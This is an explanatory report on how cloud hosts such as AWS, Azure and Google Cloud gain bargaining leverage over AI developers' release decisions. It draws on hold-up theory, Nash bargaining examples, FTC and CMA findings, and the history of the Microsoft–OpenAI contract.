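# Cloud hosts' leverage over AI developers' release decisions, and the effects of multicloud deployment

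## What does a cloud host provide to an AI developer?

In cloud computing, a business rents servers, storage or specialised chips over a network from a company that builds, powers and repairs the data centres. AI developers are now among the largest customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both depend on machines that other companies own.

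A developer's *host* is a company whose data centres train the developer's models or run them for users. The largest hosts are the *hyperscalers*, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A developer cannot release a model without machines to run it, so a host may be able to influence what the developer releases, when, and to whom. This influence is called *leverage*, the ability to change a developer's decision by threatening to withhold or worsen something it needs. Hosts supply different things, and how much leverage a host has depends a good deal on what it supplies.

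### Training, inference and weights

A modern AI model is a very large formula. Its *weights*, billions or trillions of numbers, determine its output for a given text input. *Training* finds good values for the weights. Chips repeatedly run sample text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Most leading developers therefore guard the file and sell only access to the model, usually through an *API*, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a server and receive answers.

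A rough calculation shows why AI developers need so many chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text, and a token is on average three quarters of a word. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 2,900 years to do this, while 20,000 such chips working together perfectly would need about seven and a half weeks.

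Coordinating the chips is the hard part, because they are all adjusting one model and must constantly exchange results. A slow connection leaves thousands of them idle. Builders therefore pack the chips into a few sites with specialised networking, heavy cooling and a very large power supply. Few companies can afford this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

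Inference is easier to spread across many data centres and several companies, because each copy of a model fits on a comparatively small group of chips and the copies don't need to exchange data. A developer may still use a very large number of chips in total. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

The make of chip also matters, because software tuned for one family of chips may need substantial rework before it runs well on another. Nvidia sells its processors to any buyer, supply permitting, but its widely used CUDA software works only with Nvidia chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design their own AI chips. FTC staff noted that, as of January 2025, a developer could use these chips only by renting them from the company that designed them.

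### Rented machines, managed platforms and resale

"Claude is on AWS" can mean that Anthropic rents machines from AWS, that AWS offers Claude on its own platform, or that AWS resells a service that Anthropic operates. All three are true, and people often confuse them.

With *rented machines*, the host supplies chips, electricity and networking, and the developer's own engineers run the software. Developers train their models on these machines and use them to serve much of the traffic from their own apps. The end user does not deal with the host. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, lists AWS, Google's TPU chips, Microsoft Azure and SpaceX's Colossus 1 facility in Memphis among the sources of Anthropic's capacity.

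A *managed model platform* is a service through which a cloud host's customers call models made by others. Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Customers of Google's platform send requests to Google's servers and, according to Google Cloud, have no infrastructure to manage. AWS says it operates Bedrock's inference stack, the machines and software that turn a request into an answer. Anthropic says more than 100,000 customers run Claude that way.

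In *resale*, the developer rather than the host operates the service. Under Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the service, while AWS handles login, access control and billing. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, from May 2026, says that AWS processes customer data inside its own boundary on Bedrock, while processing on the resold platform happens outside that boundary. The location has since become less clear, because Anthropic now says that processing may happen outside AWS for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026. Resale therefore does not determine whose building a service runs in.

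A cloud host can bring a developer sales even when the developer runs the product itself, mostly because the host's customers have already committed money to the host. Large companies sign multi-year spending commitments with their cloud provider, and purchases through its marketplace count towards them. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, reported that ChatGPT Enterprise went on sale in the AWS Marketplace in November 2026 and that Oracle's US customers can buy OpenAI's API with Oracle credits. In such a sale, the host provides access to customers and their committed budgets, and perhaps no computing.

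Google Cloud sells two versions of Claude, one run by Google and the other by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes the first. Google has resold the second, which has the full set of Claude API features, since 22 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Google bills customers for both. OpenAI's models reached Google Cloud in the same week, but they are harder to classify because neither company has said who operates the servers from day to day.

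The company that operates a service controls when a new model is released on it. AWS operates Bedrock, so a developer needs AWS to add its model there. A developer can release a model whenever it likes on a service it runs itself. For example, Anthropic promises all its API features "from day one" on Claude Platform on AWS, and customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS get new features at the same time as OpenAI's direct customers.

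### Training in one place, selling in three

A developer can train its models mainly on one cloud and sell them through several. Anthropic calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider, though it also uses other suppliers, as Park's list shows. It sells Claude through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry, and in April 2026 it still described Claude as the only frontier model on all three. OpenAI's models are on Azure and Bedrock, and on 21 October OpenAI announced that they were coming to Google Cloud too.

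The three cloud hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also investors in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Amazon had invested $8 billion before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. Anthropic runs Claude on chips that Amazon designs, and Amazon resells Claude to its own customers. Amazon also backs Anthropic's main competitor. AWS said this year that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). Google designs the TPU, and its Gemini models compete directly with both Claude and GPT. Even so, OpenAI is bringing its frontier models to Google Cloud (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*).

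The shares that cloud hosts hold in Anthropic carry little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a class of stock without ordinary voting rights whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Contracts can also give a host influence. The FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the host's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and at least one that gave the host advance notice of important decisions. Early notice of a launch is still much weaker than a right to stop it. The staff added that hosts had used their consultation and notice rights to varying degrees.

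### Five contract terms

These terms recur in hosting agreements, and a single agreement may combine several of them.

- *Exclusive hosting* is a contract that bars the developer from using other clouds for training, serving or selling its models, as OpenAI agreed with Microsoft in 2019.
- *Primary hosting* gives one host first place or most of the work without barring others, which is Microsoft's present position with OpenAI.
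- A *right of first refusal* lets a host supply new capacity before the developer may buy it elsewhere; Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up such a right over OpenAI's computing.
- A *parity clause* requires that a host's customers get new models and features no later, and no worse, than the developer's own customers.
- A *minimum commitment* is a sum that the developer owes for cloud capacity whether or not it uses it.

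AI developers use "primary" cloud to describe different arrangements. Under the terms in Microsoft (2026), Azure is OpenAI's primary cloud, and OpenAI's products ship there first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. OpenAI may now sell on any cloud. Anthropic's April announcement also calls AWS "primary", but doesn't mention a right to have products ship there first.

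Spending commitments often accompany an investment. In what the FTC staff call *circular spending*, a host invests in a developer, and the developer agrees to spend much of the money on the host's machines. At least one of the companies said publicly that separate teams had negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but the internal documents suggest otherwise, and one host listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. The sums have grown a great deal since the FTC staff's study. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion.

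### The parts of a release decision

A *release decision* is a developer's choice of whether, when, where, in what form and to whom to offer a model, and whether to withdraw it. A host may influence one of these choices but not the others, so it helps to consider them separately. OpenAI's move to Google Cloud is a useful example.

OpenAI first had to decide *whether* to offer its models on Google Cloud, and it chose to offer three: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The *timing* had two stages, a private preview that opened on 21 October 2026 and general availability planned for "the coming weeks". A month later, OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, was still describing a few pilots with a few customers. *Where* means both which company's cloud and which part of the world, since a host may offer a model in some regions and not in others. The *audience* was limited to business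 users approved by Google, who could test the models but not build them into live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026).

The *form* in this case was access through an API. A developer can instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Any company with suitable machines can then host this *open-weight* model. Form also covers smaller choices, such as which features come with the model and whether the customer can have its data deleted immediately after use. Google listed immediate deletion as "coming soon".

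*Withdrawal* is also part of the release decision, though it is easy to forget. OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra before the Google launch, which is why the preview carried the older GPT-6 Astra. A developer can withdraw a model that it serves itself, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it may not control when a managed platform retires a model. Anthropic tells its customers that when a partner operates the platform, the partner sets the retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's own. Google can therefore keep selling an old Claude model after Anthropic has retired it from its own API, or drop it sooner. The stakes are usually low, but the host routinely makes this part of the release decision without any threat.

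### Who hosts and who sells, late 2026

The public record is good for OpenAI and Anthropic but poor for xAI and Mistral, the other two developers in the table. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, built the Colossus site that Park now attributes to SpaceX. Tech Jacks Solutions, a minor source, describes Anthropic's reported use of the site as the first by an outside company, which implies that xAI had previously kept it for its own models. Google Cloud offers models from Mistral, a French developer, on its managed platform.

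| Developer | Hosts include | Sellers include | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Azure (primary); AWS for Bedrock; Google Cloud for the preview | OpenAI; Microsoft; AWS; Google Cloud (limited preview); Oracle (US) | Microsoft; Haranas; Digital Matters |
| Anthropic | AWS (primary); Google Cloud; Azure; SpaceX's Colossus 1 | Anthropic; AWS; Google Cloud; Microsoft | Anthropic; Park |
| xAI | Colossus, which xAI built | xAI; other sellers unconfirmed | Tech Jacks Solutions |
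| Mistral | Google Cloud for its managed platform; training host unconfirmed | Mistral; Google Cloud | Google Cloud |

Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud when Microsoft gave it general permission to sell anywhere in April.

The table omits Google and Meta because they are largely their own hosts. Google trains and serves Gemini on its own infrastructure, and Google Cloud advertises its control of every layer, from the data centre to the finished model, as a reason to buy from it. Meta also relies mainly on its own data centres. Neither company depends on a competitor for most of the machines it needs to release a model.

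## Why does depending on one host give it bargaining power?

When a developer rents its machines from a cloud host, the host may demand new terms halfway through a project. Google and Meta have little to fear from this because they own their machines. Economists call the danger *hold-up*. One side makes an investment that is useful only with a particular partner, and the partner can then ask for more, because the investor would lose the investment by leaving. The idea comes from studies of presses, mines and power plants, but it fits AI hosting fairly well.

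### The printing press and the coal mine

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to illustrate the problem. The owner installs the press for a publisher at an agreed price of $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and paying it off takes another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and offer $4,000. The owner loses money at that price, but would lose more by refusing. The publisher could push the price down almost to $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. This doesn't require a monopoly, since the owner might have had dozens of publishers to choose from before installing the press.

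The press owner may also get a higher price from the publisher by alleging a breakdown or an unusual repair bill, because a newspaper can't sell today's edition tomorrow. Suing is little help if the presses stand idle during the case, so even a clearly enforceable contract can leave room for threats of delay. Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since a book can be printed later and by any press in the country. A developer racing its competitors to release a model is more like a newspaper than a book publisher.

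Williamson (2009) argued in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that many suppliers may bid for a contract at the outset, but once the two sides have made specialised investments, each has few realistic alternatives, even when the contract comes up for renewal. These investments can be machines, locations, capacity that a supplier builds for one customer, or skills that staff learn on the job. Because such skills build up during the contract, an AI developer whose engineers spend two years learning one cloud's tools may end up more dependent than it expected when it signed.

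The original contract doesn't settle all this because it leaves some questions open. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner can supply high-ash coal and charge heavily to switch to low-ash coal, because bringing coal from another mine would be expensive. The owner has this power because an owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, a right Hart calls *residual control*. A hosting agreement might similarly leave the host to decide who gets the first delivery of a new chip, or which customer waits when two need the same capacity.

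Hart's power plant can protect itself by buying the mine, or by building halfway between several mines and paying more for transport. An AI developer can likewise own data centres or use several hosts, but both cost money before any dispute has occurred. The risk of hold-up can therefore change a developer's plans even if no host ever makes a threat, which makes its effect hard to measure from outside.

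### A formula for the split

The mathematician John Nash gave economists a standard way to calculate how two parties divide the value they create together. Call that value, the *joint surplus*, S. The *disagreement payoffs*, d for the developer and h for the host, are what each would have if they stopped dealing with each other. Bargaining strength, b, runs from 0 to 1. Then:

**developer's share = d + b(S − d − h)**

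Each side first gets what it could have had without the other, and the two then divide what remains. The formula comes from choosing the developer's share x that maximizes (x − d)ᵇ × (S − x − h)¹⁻ᵇ, where x − d is the developer's gain from agreeing and S − x − h is the host's. At the maximum, b(S − x − h) = (1 − b)(x − d), and solving for x gives the formula.

Patience is one source of bargaining strength. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model in which two parties take turns making offers and both lose from delay. The more patient party gets more. If the developer discounts the future at three times the host's rate, and offers follow one another quickly, the developer gets about a quarter of the gains from the deal.

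As an example with invented numbers, suppose a deal is worth S = 100 in total. Without it, the developer would get d = 20 and the host h = 30. The deal therefore gains them 50, which they split equally (b = 1/2), so the developer gets 20 + 25 = 45 and the host gets 55. Suppose the host then makes a new demand, such as keeping the next model off a competitor's cloud for three months. The developer is 25 better off with the host than without it, so it would accept a loss of up to 25 before leaving. If d were 50, the developer would get 60 and would accept a loss of only up to 10.

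Hold-up can turn the second situation into the first. Suppose the developer could have signed with any of several hosts at the start, and d was 50. Two years later, moving would cost it 30 in engineering work and delay, so d has fallen to 20. The service is as valuable as before, but if the two sides renegotiated from scratch, the developer's share would fall from 60 to 45.

| Illustrative case | d | h | b | Developer gets | Host gets | Largest further cost the developer would bear |
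|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to leave | 20 | 30 | 1/2 | 45 | 55 | 25 |
| Easy to leave | 50 | 30 | 1/2 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Hard to leave, developer in a hurry | 20 | 30 | 1/4 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Hard to leave, host can't easily refill the capacity | 20 | 10 | 1/2 | 55 | 45 | 35 |

The last column is an upper limit, not a forecast, and it doesn't measure the host's power by itself. The hurried developer would bear less only because the host has already taken more in the main bargain. The host would also lose by breaking off. In the first row, it would fall from 55 to 30, losing 25, the same amount as the developer. As Binmore and colleagues noted, a party can dismiss a "final offer" as bluster unless the other side would be better off carrying out the threat. A host may do better by threatening something it would lose little by doing, such as serving another customer's order first,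 than by threatening to end the whole relationship.

### What the formula leaves out

A signed contract settles many of the terms that the calculation treats as open to negotiation. In a dispute, a developer would normally keep the machines it had already rented, and the host could withhold mainly what it had not yet promised. The developer may therefore be fairly safe with the models it already serves but much more exposed with its next one, which needs new capacity. Williamson, following the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, treats a contract as a rough framework for the relationship, with the courts as a last resort. The possibility of going to court limits what either side can threaten, even if neither sues.

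Reputation and repeated dealing also restrain a host. Klein and colleagues thought that businesses rely heavily on knowing that a cheated partner will take its future orders elsewhere. A host that gained 10 by taking advantage of one developer, but lost 15 in orders from others who heard about it, would be worse off by 5. This restraint is probably weaker in AI hosting than in most industries, because few companies can supply computing on the necessary scale. It is also weaker when outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary shortage of chips.

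Economists also disagree about what belongs in d. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, found that Nash's formula matches the result of step-by-step haggling only with the proper disagreement payoffs. Three years later, Binmore and colleagues set out a rule for choosing those payoffs. If delay pushes the two sides to agree, d and h are what each side receives while the dispute continues. If the main danger is that an outside event will end the talks, they are what each side would have after that event. In both cases, the formula leaves out what a party could get by choosing to leave for good. That *outside option* matters only if it is better than the deal the party would get anyway.

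Suppose that during a dispute the developer gets 20 and the host gets 30, so that the developer's share of the deal is 45 as before. An offer worth 40 from another host changes nothing, because nobody would believe a threat to give up 45 for 40. An offer worth 50 raises the developer's share only to 50, because the current host just has to match it. The simple formula gave the developer 60 when d was 50. This difference matters when choosing suppliers, because a second cloud that already runs some of the developer's work helps throughout a dispute, while an unused offer helps only if it beats the current deal.

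*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions on real bargainers, and the outside-option rule performed well against the conventional method. The theory is still unsettled. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein pointed out that small changes in who can leave, and when, can make a threat to leave credible after all, and called it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions with another model. In both versions of the example, a better alternative never hurts the developer, but it may help less than the simple formula implies.

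### What leaving would cost a developer

Nobody has published a value of d for a real AI developer. The best evidence on the factors that determine it is the FTC staff's study of OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with their hosts. In January 2024, the FTC ordered the five companies involved to provide their agreements and related internal documents. It used a legal power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The companies supplied information through September 2024, and staff added public material up to publication in January 2025.

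The study gave outsiders a rare look at private contracts, but it has serious limits. Staff warned that the findings might not apply to other partnerships and that the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis. The published version is also heavily redacted, so many findings concern "at least one" partnership that the reader can't identify. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Andrew Ferguson, welcomed the detail on the partnerships but dissented from the section that covers switching costs. The statement does not dispute any particular switching cost.

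According to press reports that the staff collected, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years and at least $3 billion with Google. OpenAI committed to spend "billions" with Microsoft. Both developers have since promised to spend far more.

In the formula, a debt to the host hurts the developer more than a moving cost of the same size. Suppose that the developer in the first row of the table also owes the host 10 if it leaves. Its d falls from 20 to 10, the host's h rises from 30 to 40, and the developer's share falls by 10, to 35. If its moving cost rose by 10 instead, the host would not receive that money, so h would stay at 30 and the developer's share would fall by only 5. This assumes that the developer chooses to leave. A host that refused to supply machines would usually have a much weaker claim to payment for them.

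Commitments can also legitimately protect the host. A host that builds a data centre for one customer is in the same position as the press owner, and a promise of several years' rent helps protect it from a customer that demands a lower price once the centre is built. The FTC staff were more concerned that the companies combined investment and computing in the same deal. Developers might therefore accept longer commitments than they otherwise would, and might have to stay with the host to receive later investment. Hosts were by far the largest source of money and computing for the developers in the study, so a developer that left could lose both.

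**Chips and software.** A developer that relies on a host's own chips must switch chips when it leaves and rewrite the software that deals directly with them. AWS's Neuron toolkit, for example, works only with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. The FTC staff didn't estimate how much work a rewrite would take. In an accompanying blog post, the FTC listed other costs of switching chips as a question for future study and also asked about *egress fees*, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. At least one host saw its partnership as a way to stop a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

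The staff give dates for only one migration, OpenAI's move to Microsoft Azure, and their evidence is thin. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019. In December 2020, a programmer changed the public code for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and described the change as "move to azure" in the commit message, a short note attached to the change. The staff inferred from this that OpenAI was still migrating its services 17 months after the agreement.

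The message shows that someone was still changing code for Azure at that date, but the code belonged to an old model and may have been a low priority. Microsoft had already announced a supercomputer in Azure for training OpenAI's models in May 2020, so a large part of the move had happened within ten months. The 17 months is better seen as the time it took to deal with a leftover piece than as the time before OpenAI could work on Azure. A developer could probably move some of its work much faster, particularly inference on widely available chips. But even ten months is a long time in this industry, and it would delay a developer that needed a new host to train its next model.

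### What the host would lose

A host has more bargaining power if it can find another use for the machines. One host in the FTC study wrote that if its partner defaulted, it could "resell to others or consume internally" the capacity it had built. In the printing example, the press owner would have a second customer ready to pay nearly the full price.

Such customers were easy to find at the time. In 2023 one host wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, and Amazon said something similar that October. The host's advantage depends on this shortage. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, an empty data centre would be worth much less and h would fall. In the table, a fall in h from 30 to 10 raises the developer's share from 45 to 55.

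Some capacity is harder to reuse. Microsoft built its 2020 supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and the FTC staff thought other developers might have trouble adapting their models to its design. A host would also lose more than rent if a developer left, because its cloud customers want the best models and hosts in the study valued being associated with a leading developer. Some hosts were also learning from their partners. One host wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it risked missing the chance to develop the technology needed to build and run AI applications.

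A host that has invested in the developer also loses money on its shares if it harms the developer's business. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, which gave it a good reason not to do serious damage to the company over a release date. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, makes a related argument from bargaining theory that the party with the bigger share of a deal loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

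Owning shares in a developer discourages a host from cutting it off out of spite, but is a much weaker deterrent to demands that profit the host. Suppose a host owns a quarter of a developer and makes a demand that costs the developer 20. The host loses 5 through its shares. If the demand brings its cloud business only 4, the host loses 1 overall. If the demand brings in 8, the host gains 3 overall and the other shareholders bear most of the damage. The stake may therefore not stop the host from insisting on early access to a model or a delay in offering it elsewhere. All three hosts in the study also make their own models, so they could gain some of the business that a developer loses.

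### OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and largest investor, but it reportedly learned of the dismissal only just before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff had threatened to leave. By 22 November, OpenAI and Altman had agreed that he would return as chief executive, with a mostly new board.

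If hosting gives bargaining power, Microsoft should have had a lot of it. OpenAI could not quickly replace the computing Microsoft provided, so its d was low. Microsoft's h was high, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this clear publicly. The FTC study quotes him as saying that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work: "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The job offers strengthened Microsoft's position further by giving it a way to keep the researchers even if it lost OpenAI.

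The outcome suited Microsoft, but hosting may not have been the main cause. Microsoft made no public threat to withhold computing, while OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. In Hart's theory, buying the coal mine gives the power plant little extra control if nobody else can do the mine manager's job, because the manager can still demand a high price for cooperating. Similarly, OpenAI's board had the legal right to choose the chief executive but could not run the company without those staff. They might have been just as powerful if another company had offered them jobs and OpenAI had owned its data centres, although Microsoft's computing and rights to OpenAI's technology made its offer unusually attractive.

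The crisis also shows that a host can have leverage without control. Microsoft hardly knew about the board's decision beforehand and could not stop it. Its influence came afterwards, when the board had to deal with the consequences. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. The dispute was about who should run OpenAI, so it is only indirect evidence about a host's influence over releases.

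### The UK decision on Microsoft's influence

The crisis led the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to examine the partnership. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* attributes the inquiry to Microsoft's part in bringing Altman back. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page dates the first call for comments to 8 December 2023. The formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and could close the next day because most of the work was already done.

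UK merger law recognises three levels of control, as the law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains. From lowest to highest, they are *material influence*, *de facto control* (deciding a company's policy in practice without a legal majority) and *legal control*. The CMA can review a deal when a company first acquires any of these levels or moves to a higher one. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

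The CMA found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, which would normally include decisions about what to sell and when. According to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, the CMA considered Altman's dismissal and reinstatement and recent changes in the partnership. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority closed investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI partnership* lists Microsoft's investment, its involvement in governance and its supply of computing among the evidence.

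This fits the bargaining account, in which a host can discourage some of a developer's choices without making them itself, but it is a weak test of that account. The CMA assessed Microsoft's shares, governance role and computing together, so its finding of material influence doesn't show how much of that influence came from hosting. The merger rules also required a change in the level of influence, so the partnership would have fallen outside them even if Microsoft's influence had been strong since 2019, as long as it had stayed at the same legal level.

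Critics suspected that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth had affected the outcome of the CMA's probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, defended the finding but warned that it did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

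## Which contract terms have decided where and when models came out?

The clearest evidence that a hosting contract can delay a launch comes from a short passage in the FTC staff's study. In at least one of the three partnerships, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its host's cloud at parity with those on its own API. The developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the host's cloud, or attract customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there. The staff did not name the partnership, and they reviewed terms from 2024 or earlier, so the companies may have changed the clause since.

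### How a parity clause can delay a launch

Suppose a developer finishes testing a model and could put it on its own API on 1 March. If the host operates a managed model platform, its engineers also have work to do. They must get the model running on the host's chips and software, check its answers and speed, find enough machines in each region, and set up billing. If they finish on 22 March, the developer has to sit on a finished model for three weeks. If they finish on 20 February, the clause costs the developer nothing. In general:

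**launch date = the developer's ready date or the host's ready date, whichever is later**

A developer that has made this promise to two hosts must wait for the slower one. If each host is ready on time for 80% of launches and their delays are independent, both are ready on time for 64% of launches.

The developer can shorten the wait by handing the model over early, but then the host, which may be building a competing model, has it weeks before the public does. The developer can also drop features that the host can't yet support, or ask the host to waive the clause, though the host may want something in return. If the contract doesn't count a preview as a release, the developer might open the model to a few customers as a "preview". The host may not intend any delay.

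The ban on better models affects what the developer launches. For example, a new model might process video on the developer's own servers while the host's platform accepts only text and pictures. The developer could leave video out everywhere, wait for the host to support it, or argue that video doesn't make the model "substantially" better. In the last case, the launch could depend on how that vague word is interpreted.

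One host's internal documents list the kinds of parity it had asked for. Its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer released them itself. It also wanted parity in features, support, terms of service, regional availability, prices and marketing. It wanted the developer's salespeople to earn as much on sales through the host as on direct sales, presumably so that they had no reason to steer customers away from the host. These were requests, so the host may not have got all of them.

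Some agreements compared the host with other clouds rather than with the developer's own service. More than one partnership also limited how far the developer could share the benefits of the deal with the host's competitors. But a same-day launch on several clouds doesn't prove that a parity clause exists, because a developer may give its host equal treatment to sell more. One company told the FTC that a developer intended to put its hosts' platforms ahead of its own service, and the developers in the study wanted the business customers that hosts could bring them.

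### Consultation and advance notice

The FTC staff found consultation and notice rights, which are weaker than a parity clause, but the published study contains little detail on them. One partnership gave the host "input" on a subject that the FTC blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered releases. The staff also did not publish the length of any notice period.

Advance notice can still be useful to a host that can't stop a launch. If a developer had to announce each launch to its host 30 days ahead, the host could reserve machines for it, object while the plans could still change, or bring forward a competing model of its own. The developer would welcome the extra machines but might regret disclosing the date early.

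A host can also learn of plans through the developer's board. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. In November 2023, Microsoft had neither a shared director nor an observer on OpenAI's board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before everyone else. It later gained an observer seat, and when it gave that up in 2024, a spokesperson told reporters that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

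### Exclusivity, 2019 to January 2025

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the best-documented case because the companies announced each major change. The announcements briefly summarize long contracts, but they are specific enough to show what OpenAI could release on only one cloud.

OpenAI announced in July 2019 that Microsoft would become "our exclusive cloud provider", as quoted by FTC staff. From then on, OpenAI had to run its models on Azure. The announcement set no launch dates, and exclusive hosting did not stop OpenAI from publishing the weights of the full version of GPT-2 that November for anyone to download.

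In September 2020, Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Only Microsoft could obtain a copy of the underlying model and build it into its own products. OpenAI could still let other companies send requests to GPT-3 through its API, but it could not give them the model itself.

Microsoft restated the hosting terms in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, saying Azure would "power all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services". This covered models OpenAI was still developing as well as those it already sold. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the exclusivity from 2023, but OpenAI's own statement shows it began in 2019.

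Azure was the only public cloud with OpenAI's most capable models built in, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. The Next Web reported in a separate article that Superhuman, the productivity-software company formerly known as Grammarly, went to Microsoft for AI services for this reason. Microsoft could use another company's model to win a customer's cloud business, which helps explain why it valued exclusivity.

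In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusive hosting and took a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity. If another supplier offered OpenAI a data centre, waiting for Microsoft's reply could delay model training. Such a right can also discourage other suppliers, who may not want to spend months preparing an offer that Microsoft can take over.

OpenAI could now look elsewhere for computing capacity, but the rules on selling its models hardly changed. Microsoft remained the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's API, as SiliconANGLE points out. This exclusivity lasted another 15 months, during which OpenAI could train a model in another company's data centre but not offer it through that company's cloud.

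### Different rules for different products, October 2025

The contract that Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025 ended the right of first refusal but kept OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure. OpenAI could develop some products jointly with other companies, but any API products that resulted also had to stay on Azure. Products that were not APIs could run on any cloud, which seems to include apps that people use directly, such as ChatGPT.

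US national security customers were an exception and could get OpenAI's API on whichever cloud they used, so a defence agency could have access to a model on a cloud where a bank didn't. Microsoft gave no reason for the exception, but an agency whose sensitive data sits on another company's approved cloud can't easily move it to Azure just to use one model.

OpenAI was also "now able" to release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria", which Microsoft did not publish. The criteria probably set a maximum capability, to keep OpenAI from giving away the models that Microsoft was paying to have exclusively, but the published wording could also describe a minimum.

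The API restriction was due to last until OpenAI reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, because it could then sell its API anywhere. The October contract made an early declaration harder. Under the terms Microsoft published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI, although The Next Web described Microsoft as the judge.

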